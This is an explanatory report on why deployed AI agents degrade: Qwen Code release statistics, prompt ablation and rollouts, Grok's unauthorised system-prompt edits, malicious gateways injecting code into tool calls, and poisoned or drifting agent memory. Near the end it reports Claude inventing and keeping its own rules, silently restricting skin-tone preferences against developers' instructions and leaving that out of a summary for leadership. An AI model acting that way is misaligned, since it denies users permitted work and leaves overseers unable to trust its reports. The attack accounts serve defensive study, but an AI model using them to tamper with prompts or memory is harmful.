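The two runs of a task had the same outcome 87.7% of the time, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that the differences between releases were real. Their own figures suggest more caution. If $p$ is the chance that the agent solves a particular task, two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. The average disagreement was 12.3%, so the average of $p(1-p)$ is about 0.0615, and the standard deviation of a score based on 100 runs is

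$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0615}{100}} \approx 0.025,$$

or 2.5 percentage points. Among 35 identical releases, the best and the worst would typically differ by about 10 points through chance alone. The actual difference was 16. Changes to the harness therefore probably did affect how many bugs the agent fixed, but a large part of the spread could be noise.

The largest improvement the paper reports between consecutive releases was 7 points, from 27% to 34%. The later release included a five-line change to the default sampling settings, which may well have helped. But the difference between two releases has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so among 34 such differences we would expect one or two this large even if nothing had changed.

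The researchers also report that regressions most often went with changes to two parts of the harness: the code that formats requests for the model and reads its replies, and the code that manages the context. This makes sense, since both determine what the model sees, but the statistical support is weak. The study related nine properties of the changes in each of ten components to three measures of quality, in two separate analyses, for up to 540 correlations. At a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 27 significant results if all 540 were tested, and the paper lists 11. It describes a correction for multiple testing, but the p-values it prints match uncorrected ones.

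The paper also gives conflicting success rates for version 0.5.0, its main example of a risky change to the request code. The rate is 32.5% in one passage and 27% in another. The list of risky components is best read as a guide to where a team should test first.

The study covers one harness, one model and 50 tasks, none of which would take an engineer more than four hours. A stronger model might handle a longer prompt or new tools better. The ten-minute limit may also have put later releases at a disadvantage, because an agent that takes more turns is more likely to run out of time. And the developers may have tuned later releases for newer Qwen models, in which case the old model would have missed some of the benefit. None of this undermines the finding about tokens, which was consistent across both runs and held when the researchers compared each task with its own average.

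### Removing one line at a time

The method that exposed the word limits is called prompt ablation. The team runs a set of tasks with the full prompt, removes one line, runs the tasks again and compares the scores. If $C$ is the full prompt and $C_{-i}$ the prompt without line $i$, the effect of that line is

$$\Delta_i = Q(C) - Q(C_{-i}).$$

A negative $\Delta_i$ means that the system does better without the line. Small effects take many runs to detect. With the noise level of the Qwen Code study, a 3-point drop would be indistinguishable from noise in 100 runs of each version. About 1,200 runs of each would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to 1 point, enough to detect such a drop fairly reliably.

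Removing one line at a time can also miss lines that do the same harm. If one line limits answers to 100 words and another requires brevity, the agent may stay too brief when only one of them is removed, so both appear harmless. Removing lines in pairs would reveal this, but a prompt of 60 lines has 1,770 pairs. A team can instead test pairs of lines on the same subject, and test each new line when it is added, while few lines could be causing a problem.

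Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Testing each model matters because a line that helps one can be useless or harmful for another. For Opus 4.7 at low effort, Anthropic's documentation suggests telling the model to think carefully before it responds. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5* reports that, for Opus 5.5, the company suggests removing such lines from chat applications. When Anthropic removed them in a chat product, replies started sooner and their quality did not clearly decline.

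Settings need the same treatment. Reasoning counts towards an application's limit on output length, and developers cannot turn reasoning off in Opus 5.5, as they could in Opus 5. If an application ran Opus 5 without reasoning and with a tight limit, Opus 5.5 may stop in the middle of an answer under the same limit. Anthropic has also told its own developers to apply any change meant for one model only to that model. Such a rule would have prevented the word limits from being applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

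All of this depends on knowing what the prompt contained on a given day. Teams can keep prompts under version control, as they do with code, to record the date, author and reason for each change and to restore earlier versions. Anthropic says it has built tools that make its prompt changes easier to review and audit.

A version number may not describe everything a user is running. During the Claude Code incident, experiments on the server and in the display code made sessions behave differently from one another, so a useful record also has to include which experiments were active.

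### Soak periods and gradual rollout

During a soak period, a change runs for a limited group before the team releases it more widely. The period is meant to catch faults that take time to appear. For example, a ten-minute test can't trigger a bug that appears only after a session has been idle for an hour, but a group of people using the program for a week will leave many sessions idle that long.

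In a gradual rollout, the team gives the change to a small share of users first and increases the share in steps. This limits how many people a fault can hurt. If the team picks the first users at random, it can also compare them with everyone else over the same days, so a change in the kind of work people bring doesn't distort the result.

Teams often control such changes with feature flags, which turn a piece of code on or off without a new release. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week project in August 2026 in which Anthropic's engineers sped up the Claude website and desktop app. They added nearly 200 flags, put risky changes behind them and released the riskiest to employees first. According to the team, none of the more than 3,000 changes caused an incident for customers or had to be undone.

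In that project, timings were too noisy to serve as a test, so Claude, which wrote the changes, counted the instructions the processor executed, a number that is the same every time. On one heavily used piece of code, an automated check then rejected any change that raised the count. There is no such number for the quality of an agent's work. Token use is noisier than an instruction count but easy to measure. A check on average tokens per task could have caught the 52% jump in Qwen Code before its release.

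Testing changes on employees works only if they use the same version as customers. Many of Anthropic's staff were using a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, and the company has since promised that more of them will use the exact public version. It also promised soak periods, a broader set of evaluations and gradual rollouts for any change that might trade quality for something else.

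These controls would probably have helped most with the caching bug, if someone had compared sessions that had been idle with those that had not. A broader set of evaluations caught the problem with the word limits, but four days too late. Anthropic's tests had already shown a loss from the lower effort default, which the company judged acceptable. Testing on harder tasks might have changed that judgement, and a gradual rollout might have brought complaints earlier and from fewer people.

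Gradual rollouts make a decline harder to diagnose from outside. During a rollout, two people using the same version of the same product can get different results, and neither knows whether they have received the change. Their reports then look inconsistent, much as the complaints about Claude Code did.

### A restriction that users could not see

Sometimes the responsible team makes answers worse on purpose. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added hidden restrictions on some requests about language model research to stop competitors from using Fable 5 to build rival systems, which its terms of service already prohibited. The restrictions could change an answer without any explanation to the user, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). After users complained, Anthropic withdrew the restrictions on June 10, two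 days after they took effect. Edwin Arbus, who handles the company's product and community communication, said it had been wrong not to tell users. Anthropic said it would instead notify people when it blocks a request or sends it elsewhere.

Arbus was responding to complaints that Claude obstructs long machine-learning projects. He denied that Anthropic had trained it to sabotage work and attributed some of the problem to excessive caution. During a long task, Claude can make up rules for itself and keep following them after they are no longer useful. Anthropic has seen this in Fable 5 and Opus 5.5. Until it has a fix, Anthropic recommends asking Claude to review the rules it has set itself and drop those it no longer needs.

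A researcher whose project stalls can't easily tell a rule Claude invented from a hidden restriction the company imposed. Asking Claude to drop its rules is an easy first test, because doing so would not remove a restriction imposed from outside the conversation.

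## Unauthorised changes to system prompts

Anthropic tested its word limits for several weeks before adding them to Claude Code's system prompt, but a prompt can also change without any test or approval. Someone can edit the text in a minute, whereas new weights need a training run and new code normally needs a build and a release. The edit can take effect on every user's next request. Yet *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a large study of system prompts, calls the prompt the main control mechanism available to product teams.

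Companies usually protect code with a version history, reviews and limits on who can release it, but a prompt may sit in a database or settings page without these protections. On February 28, 2026, an AI agent run by the security company CodeWall broke into the database behind Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal chatbot. The agent could write to the database, which also held Lilli's system prompts. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, an attacker could have rewritten the prompts with a single database command, without touching the code. CodeWall does not report that anyone did this, and McKinsey closed the unprotected access points on March 2. CodeWall sells this kind of test, and its warning that a changed prompt leaves no log trail is too strong, because a database can log changes.

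### February 2025: an instruction to ignore certain sources

The best-known cases involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made it without asking anyone. Babuschkin also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

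Users saw the instruction and xAI confirmed it, so it almost certainly existed. Babuschkin's posts are the only source for who added it and why.

Removing the instruction may not have restored the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok remained more guarded about Musk and Trump. In tests that April, it no longer named them as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects fine-tuning or another control outside the prompt. Different search results could also have contributed.

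### May 2025: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers questions on Musk's social network X. The bot then began answering questions on unrelated subjects with claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, for which there is little evidence. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives examples of these questions, which were about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and the names of HBO's streaming service. CNBC reproduced the behaviour.

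In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had circumvented the existing code review for prompts. xAI did not say who made the change, publish its wording or explain how it got past the review.

Much of what people believe about the incident comes from Grok's output. One reply attributed the incident to "some rogue employee", but the model had no evident source for this beyond xAI's public statement. The supposed text of the temporary prompt, which told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives, also came from Grok. If that text is genuine, it might explain Grok's replies on May 15 that questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. As of The Decoder's report, xAI had not said whether those replies had the same cause.

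### July 2025: old instructions return

Two changes preceded the third incident. Over the weekend of July 5 and 6, xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to other code brought back outdated instructions, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). On July 8, the bot praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and spread antisemitic stereotypes. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

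xAI blamed the outdated instructions. They told the bot that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. In a thread full of hateful posts, a bot that follows such instructions will tend to produce another one. xAI says that it identified these lines through ablations, the method that exposed Anthropic's word limits.

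In a letter to members of Congress, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, called the incident "a bug, plain and simple". According to Jewish Insider, which obtained the letter, Lim said the company had not altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. xAI had blamed the February and May incidents on unauthorised changes, but it attributed this one to a faulty update and did not accuse anyone of breaking the rules.

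NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) instead traces the behaviour to the line added over the weekend. The timing fits xAI's account somewhat better, because the worst posts came after the later update. But xAI removed the weekend line on the same Tuesday that it disabled the bot, so the bot's recovery does not show which change caused the behaviour. The two changes may have caused it together. Ablation results could settle the question, but xAI published only its conclusions.

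The model's weights may also have contributed to the failure. Willison's *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* quotes the developer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change of prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism, though he cites no test of this. If he is right, the prompt triggered the failure, but the unchanged weights determined how bad it could get.

### How xAI's remedies held up

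After the May incident, xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

The first promise is hard to assess because xAI already had a review process in May. Removing direct write access to the live prompt would help if the person responsible had that access, but not if a reviewer approved the change without reading it or someone misused an emergency procedure. The July failure came from a code update, so a rule about editing prompts might not have covered it. Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025), in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, asked whether tests had shown any sign of antisemitism before the May and July updates. Lim's reply to another group of lawmakers mentioned "extensive evaluations" before every update and promised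 additional tests, but the passages that Jewish Insider quotes give no results.

xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and began investigating immediately, but the 16-hour incident continued until about 3 p.m. Pacific time. A monitoring team can limit the damage from a public bot only if it has the authority to switch the bot off while others look for the cause.

Publishing the prompts has had mixed results. It let outsiders read the weekend line in July, and a week later xAI published further corrections to Grok's prompts, which Willison (2025) could link to and quote. But in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that the line about offending people, one of the instructions xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts, was missing from the published history. xAI updated the repository by hand, so the omission may not have been deliberate.

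xAI seems to have since lost interest in publishing Grok's prompts. In September 2026, its GitHub page showed that the prompt repository had last changed on November 18, 2025, while several of the company's other repositories had changed within the previous six weeks. Either Grok's prompts stayed the same for nearly ten months or the public copy was out of date.

### Why a published prompt may differ from the one in use

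A published prompt is a copy of only part of what the harness sends to the model. The harness may also send the date, the user's details or extra instructions for an experiment. If a code change makes it load an old file, as apparently happened in July, the model receives different instructions even though nobody has edited the published text.

Companies also rarely publish their system prompts, and what they publish is incomplete. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that only two of eight companies, Anthropic and xAI, published the prompts of their main chatbots. Anthropic's published prompts left out the descriptions of the model's tools and did not apply to its API. Developers who write their own system prompt may not know everything the model receives either. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API and got the correct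 answer, although he had not supplied the date. He concluded that OpenAI was adding a hidden prompt.

Asking a model to print its instructions is not a reliable way to check them. When Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok, appeared to reveal its system prompt, Willison noted that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search. A model can also invent a plausible prompt or leave out part of the real one.

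### Controlling who can change a prompt

The operator can see the exact text, so it can do much more than an outsider to prevent these failures. A workable system has five steps:

1. Restrict write access. The running application can read the prompt but cannot change it, and only the release system can install a new version. An intruder who got into Lilli's database through the application would then have been unable to rewrite the prompts.
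2. Require a second reviewer. The release system rejects any prompt that a second person has not approved, so an employee cannot skip the review by ignoring the rule.
3. Record a hash with every response. A hash function such as SHA-256 converts a text of any length into a 256-bit number, and changing a single comma produces a completely different number. For each prompt $p$, the server calculates $h = H(p)$ and stores it with the response.
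4. Raise an alarm when $h \notin A$, where $A$ is the set of approved hashes. During a gradual rollout, $A$ contains the hashes of both the old and the new prompt.
5. Roll back. The server returns to the last approved prompt, together with the code that assembled it.

The hash has to cover the text sent to the model. If the server hashes only the stored file, it will miss old instructions that the harness adds later. But if the text includes the date, a hash of the entire text will change every day. The operator can instead hash each fixed block separately, record the order of the blocks, and check that variable fields contain only what they should, such as a valid date.

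The controls differ in what they would catch:

| Unauthorised change | Second reviewer | Hash of the stored file | Hash of the assembled prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee edits the prompt without asking | Yes, if the release system enforces it | Yes | Yes |
| A code update brings back old instructions | Only if the reviewer sees the assembled prompt | No | Yes |
| An intruder rewrites the prompt in a database | No | Yes | Yes |
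| An outside service adds text after the prompt leaves the operator | No | No | No |

Anyone who can edit both the prompt and the list of approved hashes can change the prompt without triggering the alarm, so different people should control them. A matching hash shows only that the prompt was approved, so quality tests are still needed before release.

Rolling back a prompt does not erase what the system has already published. About a week after the July incident, xAI reported that when users asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname, it sometimes searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI had to add an instruction telling the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

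### Tampering through gateways in 2026

Many applications send requests to one of several model providers through a gateway, also called a router or relay. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how the gateway chooses an account with a provider, forwards the request and passes the reply back. A gateway that handles requests in plain text can change both the prompt and the reply, and the operator's own log would still show the hash of the approved prompt.

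Some gateways tamper with a model's output. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) studied malicious routers that handle tool calls for agents in *Your Agent Is Mine*. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, one of the 28 paid routers they examined and eight of the 400 free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls. The altered calls were still in a valid format, so an agent would have run them. These routers changed the model's output rather than its system prompt, but to a user, the assistant would appear to have started issuing harmful commands.

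Evidence of added prompts is less direct. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, sent the same questions to 20 relays and to the official services for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. In the first round, they flagged nine relays whose answers differed from the official ones on at least one model. In the worst case, a relay selling access to Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for Anthropic's own service.

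Five relays also reported at least 4,200 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. For one question to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted 36 input tokens, while three relays counted about 4,400, of which 4,224 came from the cache. A long system prompt that the relay adds to every request would produce this pattern, but so would false accounting. Wu and colleagues could not see what the relays sent on, so they could not tell which it was. The extra tokens did not always come with worse answers. One relay reported about 4,200 extra tokens for GPT-6 Astra in the second round, when its accuracy on that model was almost the same as OpenAI's.

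An added instruction could do this kind of damage. In an early pilot, Opus 5's score rose from 6 out of 40 to 20 out of 40 when the researchers removed an explicit instruction about refusals, but they did not isolate the instruction's effect. They found no injected content in 3,332 replies to simple requests for code and installation help. However, the sample of relays was not random, and such requests might not trigger an attack aimed at agents with real tools and passwords.

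Attackers can also take over a gateway that a company runs itself. In March and October 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway. Tech Trenches, a software engineering blog, reports that the October version stole credentials, including the keys that some installations held for model providers. Its report mentions no altered prompts or answers. After the March attack, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) listed SHA-256 hashes for the releases its developers had audited. A matching hash can confirm that a customer has the same file as the publisher, but the hashes will also match if an attacker has corrupted the release itself.

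A customer can check whether a gateway adds text to prompts by sending the same short request through it and directly to the provider, then comparing the input-token counts. If the gateway's count is thousands of tokens higher, the customer has good reason to ask the operator what the gateway adds. Matching counts are weaker evidence that nothing was added, because the gateway reports its own count.

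## Agents that alter other agents' memory, instructions and code

An AI agent often has permission to change what other agents receive, unlike an intruder or a careless employee who changes a prompt without permission. Companies increasingly divide a job among several agents, which leave notes for each other, share a memory and sometimes edit the files that control the next run. If one agent makes a mistake, later requests will include it. In the formula for a reply, $p(y \mid x;\ W, S, C, M)$, one agent's output becomes part of another agent's $M$ or $C$, while the weights $W$ stay the same. The cause of the decline is then in the deployment, even though a model wrote the faulty text.

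How long a mistake lasts, and how far it spreads, depends on where the agent writes it:

| Route | What the agent writes | Who reads it | Why the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a record | A note, a result or a tool in a shared store | Any agent that searches the store or calls the tool | The record stays until someone removes it |
| Rewriting memory | A new version or summary of an existing entry | The same agent in later sessions, and any agent that shares its memory | The new version replaces the old one, which may be lost |
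| Editing instructions or code | A change to a prompt, setting, tool or program | Every later run that loads the changed file | Later runs follow the change and store new memories under it |

### How a false record becomes an accepted fact

Suppose a company uses several agents to handle its contracts. One agent misreads a supplier's contract and writes "notice period: 60 days" in a shared file, when the correct period is 30 days. A second agent reads the file, drafts a letter to the supplier and records "sent letter confirming 60-day notice period". A third agent, asked how much notice the company must give, finds two entries that agree, and nothing in the file shows that both come from the same misreading.

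The copy makes the error look better supported than it is. Suppose each agent reads a contract correctly 90% of the time, and 30 and 60 days were equally likely beforehand. One record of 60 days then has a 90% chance of being right. If two agents had read the contract independently and agreed, the odds would be $0.9^2 : 0.1^2$, or 81 to 1, a 98.8% chance. But the second agent never read the contract, so the chance is still 90%. An agent that counts the copy as a second source will be too confident and may not check the contract.

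In ordinary document search, an error affects only the answers that retrieve it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with memory that agents can write to as well as read, where errors accumulate. An agent can save a claim it invented, or a sentence an attacker planted on a web page, and treat it as established knowledge from then on.

A shared record can also cause errors without containing a false statement. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, gives the example of an agent that registers a tool called `normalize_data` and sets it to write the year first in dates. Another agent later calls the tool by name, expecting the month first, and its analysis goes wrong. A standard log would show only a successful tool call.

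Wang also measured how long different kinds of planted content keep affecting a model. The main test used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Wang planted the content, added unrelated turns, and checked at intervals whether the model still followed it, with ten runs for each kind. Preferences and instructions, such as "always recommend Python", affected every run both at the start and ten turns later. A planted sign-off style affected nine runs at the start but only one by the end. The model rejected the false claim that Lyon is the capital of France every time.

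Wang's explanation is that the model can compare a false fact with what it learned in training, but has nothing to compare a preference with. This comparison doesn't protect every model, since two Qwen coding models kept repeating false facts in a longer test. It would also help little with the contract, because no model learned that supplier's notice period in training. A wrong entry about it would probably persist as a preference does. Most of what companies store in an agent's memory is likewise something the model didn't learn in training.

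### How rewriting changes what a memory means

In many recent systems, the agent decides when to add, update or delete an entry in its memory. Lam and colleagues describe some systems that train the agent to make these decisions by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for doing later tasks well. Updating an entry saves space and can remove outdated facts, but it also overwrites the text needed to check the new version.

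Repeatedly summarizing a memory entry loses details, as happens when a harness compacts a long session, and can also make the entry broader. For example, an agent might store "the user chose the cheapest courier for a box of old books". A later summary shortens this to "the user prefers the cheapest courier", and the next one to "the user prefers the cheapest option". Each version is a fair summary of the one before, but an agent that reads the last might choose the cheapest backup plan for a hospital's records.

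Lam and colleagues call this gradual distortion semantic drift. They explain how it can happen but don't measure how fast it does.

### Preferences that affect unrelated work

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measures how memories of a user's personal habits affect an agent's professional work. In each of its 105 scenarios, from fields such as healthcare, finance and law, the agent has to call a tool and choose its settings, and the habits in its memory have nothing to do with the task. In one scenario, the agent must merge a large product catalogue and can choose "quick" or "comprehensive" validation. Its memory records that the user likes to skim novels, which is no reason to choose the quick check.

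Each scenario has a set $P^*$ of critical settings and a list of values that count as degraded. The researchers ran every scenario with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that reflected one habit, such as impatience or thrift. If $D_c$ is the set of critical settings that moved from their no-memory value to a degraded one under condition $c$, the degradation rate and the drift are

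$$r_c = \frac{|D_c|}{|P^*|}, \qquad \Delta = r_b - r_n,$$

where $b$ stands for biased memories and $n$ for neutral ones. Suppose a tool has four critical settings. If three become worse with the biased memories and one with the neutral memories, then $r_b = 0.75$, $r_n = 0.25$ and $\Delta = 0.5$. Subtracting $r_n$ removes any harm that comes from having memories in the prompt at all.

All eight models drifted. Their degradation rates ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. The drift $\Delta$ was between 0.33 and 0.78.

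These figures are for worst cases. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write each scenario, then revise it over four attempts to cause as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. They kept the version that caused the most drift, after people had checked that it was realistic and that the memories were irrelevant. The results show that the fault can be severe, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it. Most of the other models drifted more than GPT-5.2, so the scenarios did not just exploit a weakness specific to the model they were tuned on.

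Part of the effect came from shared words. A memory about a "quick" read may make a setting called "quick" more likely. To test this, the researchers gave each scenario memories that came from a different one and shared no words with its request or settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro's drift fell only from 0.742 to 0.632, but GPT-5.4's fell from 0.430 to 0.177, so shared wording accounted for more than half of GPT-5.4's drift.

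Dabas and colleagues then had three widely used memory programs select what to store from simulated conversations, and the drift persisted. The programs often stored a preference as a general rule without its personal context, much as in the courier example, so the model couldn't tell that the rule didn't apply. But keeping the context isn't enough to prevent the drift, because in the main test every memory stated its personal context in full and the models still misapplied it.

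An experiment on the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B suggests why. The biased memories moved the activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to behave that way. The model seems to process a memory such as "this user hates waiting in queues" partly as an instruction to hurry.

The researchers also scanned the public descriptions of 6,062 real tools on 288 servers and flagged 608 with settings that seemed open to this kind of drift. They then put 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools through the same stress test with GPT-5.2. The test produced drift in 42 of the flagged tools and three of the unflagged ones. In one case, the agent made a GitLab code repository public instead of private, which would have exposed software subject to US health privacy rules. If the rates in both samples hold for all the tools scanned, about 840 of them (14%) are susceptible, and the scan missed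 nearly two fifths of those. This estimate is rough because the rate for unflagged tools is based on three cases.

### Errors that spread along a chain of agents

When agents work in sequence, each one's output is the next one's input. Wang tested a chain made up of a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator. Without any checks between them, the share of outputs that reflected the planted content rose from 40% to 75% along the chain. The validator at the end did not prevent this, probably because it was working from the same contaminated material.

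A modest risk at each handover is enough to produce such a rise. Suppose 40% of outputs are contaminated after the first agent, each of the three handovers contaminates a clean output with probability $h$, and no agent ever removes an error. Then

$$1 - (1 - 0.40)(1 - h)^3 = 0.75,$$

which gives $h \approx 0.25$. At the same rate, a chain of eight agents would end with about 92% of its outputs contaminated. Real agents do sometimes correct each other, so this is an upper estimate for a longer chain.

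Checking each transfer stopped the spread completely. The check compared what an agent passed on with reference outputs that Wang had generated before planting anything. A company rarely has correct outputs to compare with, because if it did, it would have little need for the agents. Wang therefore treats the result as the most that checking could achieve.

Contamination also doesn't always make the work fail. In a separate experiment of 6,000 runs, Wang compared agents with and without tool names and events that persist between runs. The persistent state shifted behaviour by about 5% on average, but the success rate stayed between 74.4% and 74.7% in every condition. The paper's statistics need some caution, since Wang withdrew several significance tests from earlier versions, in one case because the stored data could not reproduce the result, and used a language model to judge most of the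 outputs.

### Edits that outlast their reversal

Agents can also change the instructions that govern later runs. Some edit their own tools and configuration while they work, and some can rewrite a file that describes their character. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) discusses one such agent, Aineko, and examines what happens when an operator notices a bad edit and restores the old file.

Tallam ran a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini. The original self-description told the agent to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty. An edited version told it to be concise and decisive, with few caveats. Under the edited version, the agent went through a series of conversations in which users rewarded speed and confidence, and it decided what to remember. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memory in place. In each condition, the agent answered five questions on which haste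 could be costly, such as whether to approve a vendor's contract or deploy an urgent software fix, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers:

| Condition | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

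Tallam calculates the share of the change in style that survived the reversal:

$$H = \frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68.$$

The reversal did even less for the other two scores. Thoroughness had fallen from 7.0 to 3.8 and recovered only to 4.0, so about 94% of the loss remained. The same is true of awareness of uncertainty. An engineer who compared the restored file with the original would find them identical and might conclude that the problem was fixed.

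Tallam calls the experiment a narrow proof of concept, with one model family and a handful of tasks. It also lacks a control agent that had the same training conversations under the original description. The users in those conversations rewarded speed, so the memory might have made the agent hasty even without the edit. The experiment is therefore good evidence that restoring a prompt may not restore behaviour while the memory remains, but weaker evidence that the edit caused the lasting change. Tallam also supplied both descriptions, so the result doesn't show how often an agent would make a harmful edit on its own.

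### Agents that improve themselves

Some developers let an agent improve prompts. The agent writes several versions of a prompt, runs each on a set of test tasks and keeps the one with the highest score. This can work well, but it can also pick a prompt that scored well by chance. In the Qwen Code study, a score based on 100 runs had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points from chance alone. If an agent tries 20 equally good prompts, the best score will on average be about 4.7 points above their true score. The agent will record an improvement that doesn't exist, and the new wording may do worse on tasks that the test set omits. Running the winning prompt again on fresh tasks would reveal the error.

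A system that keeps modifying itself in this way is often called a self-evolving agent. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for when this goes wrong. They studied agents that change their model, memory, tools or workflow, and found problems even in agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some became less safe as they accumulated memories. Others introduced security flaws into tools they wrote and then reused.

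The study is mainly about safety, so it is only indirect evidence about the quality of ordinary answers. It covers causes in both the model and its deployment, because some of the agents change their own model as well as their memory or tools.

### Figures from simulated agents

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much larger losses over long periods in simulated systems. Task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6% in systems that have drifted, and people have to intervene about three times as often. Drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Rath simulated 847 workflows based on the typical behaviour of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and did not measure a decline in running agents.

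A simulation can show what would happen if agents changed in a certain way, but not whether they do change that way. The paper's very small p-values show only that two groups of simulated workflows differ. Its remedies include summarising old interactions, sending work to more stable agents and adding examples of early good behaviour to the prompt. Together they removed 81.5% of the simulated drift, but this doesn't show whether they would work on real agents.

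Rath describes the work as simulation in the abstract, but writes in the results section that the fall in success "validates" agent drift as a serious concern. Others have begun to build on the paper. Lam and colleagues, for example, cite it when they warn that agents may reinforce poor ways of working. The warning is reasonable, but the 42% relative fall in success should not appear in a risk assessment as a measured rate.

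### Keeper's allegation against Claude

Evidence from real deployments is scarce. Dabas and colleagues used descriptions of real tools in a test environment, and Wang's scenarios were synthetic. Wang describes how a malicious plugin could survive a restart of AutoGPT, an agent program, but presents this as a constructed scenario.

One recent report comes from a working product, but it remains one company's allegation. On November 27, 2026, Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper, wrote on X that Claude had silently added rules to the company's software that ignored members' stated preferences about skin tone. La Nación's *Programadores acusan a la IA Claude de “sabotear” su trabajo* (2026) reports that the developers' instructions to Claude explicitly provided for these preferences. Kozloski also accused Claude of deliberately sabotaging a model that estimates members' IQ.

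Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* gives the most detailed account, a timeline based on an engineer's Claude sessions, Slack messages and the code's change history. On October 20, the head of machine learning at Keeper, the startup, asked for members' ethnicities for the matching model to use. About half an hour later, a sub-agent acting as a critic extended an existing restriction to cover skin tone. On October 22, Claude allegedly recorded that the restriction would stay unless the team lead approved a change, but left skin tone out of a shorter Slack update meant for the company's leadership. That evening, it reportedly told the engineer that its approach was to keep members' skin-tone preferences.

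If this timeline is right, the rule passed from a sub-agent into the project's records and then into the product, while the summary for the people in charge left out what they most needed to see. Kozloski said it altered the preferences of about 6.5% of members.

The published evidence supports some of these claims better than others. Kozloski showed a change to the live code, co-authored by Claude Opus 5.5, that treats skin tone as a protected field. He also showed a test in which a member's preference disappears. He has not released the logs behind the claim about the IQ model, but he offered to show his evidence to independent researchers by screen share.

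Kozloski found the rules by asking another company's model, Gemini 4 Neon, to search the code for subtle sabotage by Anthropic's models. Such a search can find a suspicious rule but can't establish why the rule is there. Asking Claude for its reasons wouldn't establish that either. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* quotes the software founder Drew Breunig, who points out that a model questioned after a failed session almost always apologises, even if its decision was correct.

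Anthropic's Edwin Arbus denied sabotage and attributed some of the complaints to Claude's habit of following rules it had made for itself. According to RBC-Ukraine, Arbus said the company sees this in its own work too. Both Anthropic's explanation and Keeper's timeline indicate that an agent can invent a rule and keep applying it. The two accounts differ on whether anyone intended the result, which neither the code nor the timeline can establish.

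### Remedies

Researchers have tested remedies for these problems only in laboratories, and some not at all.

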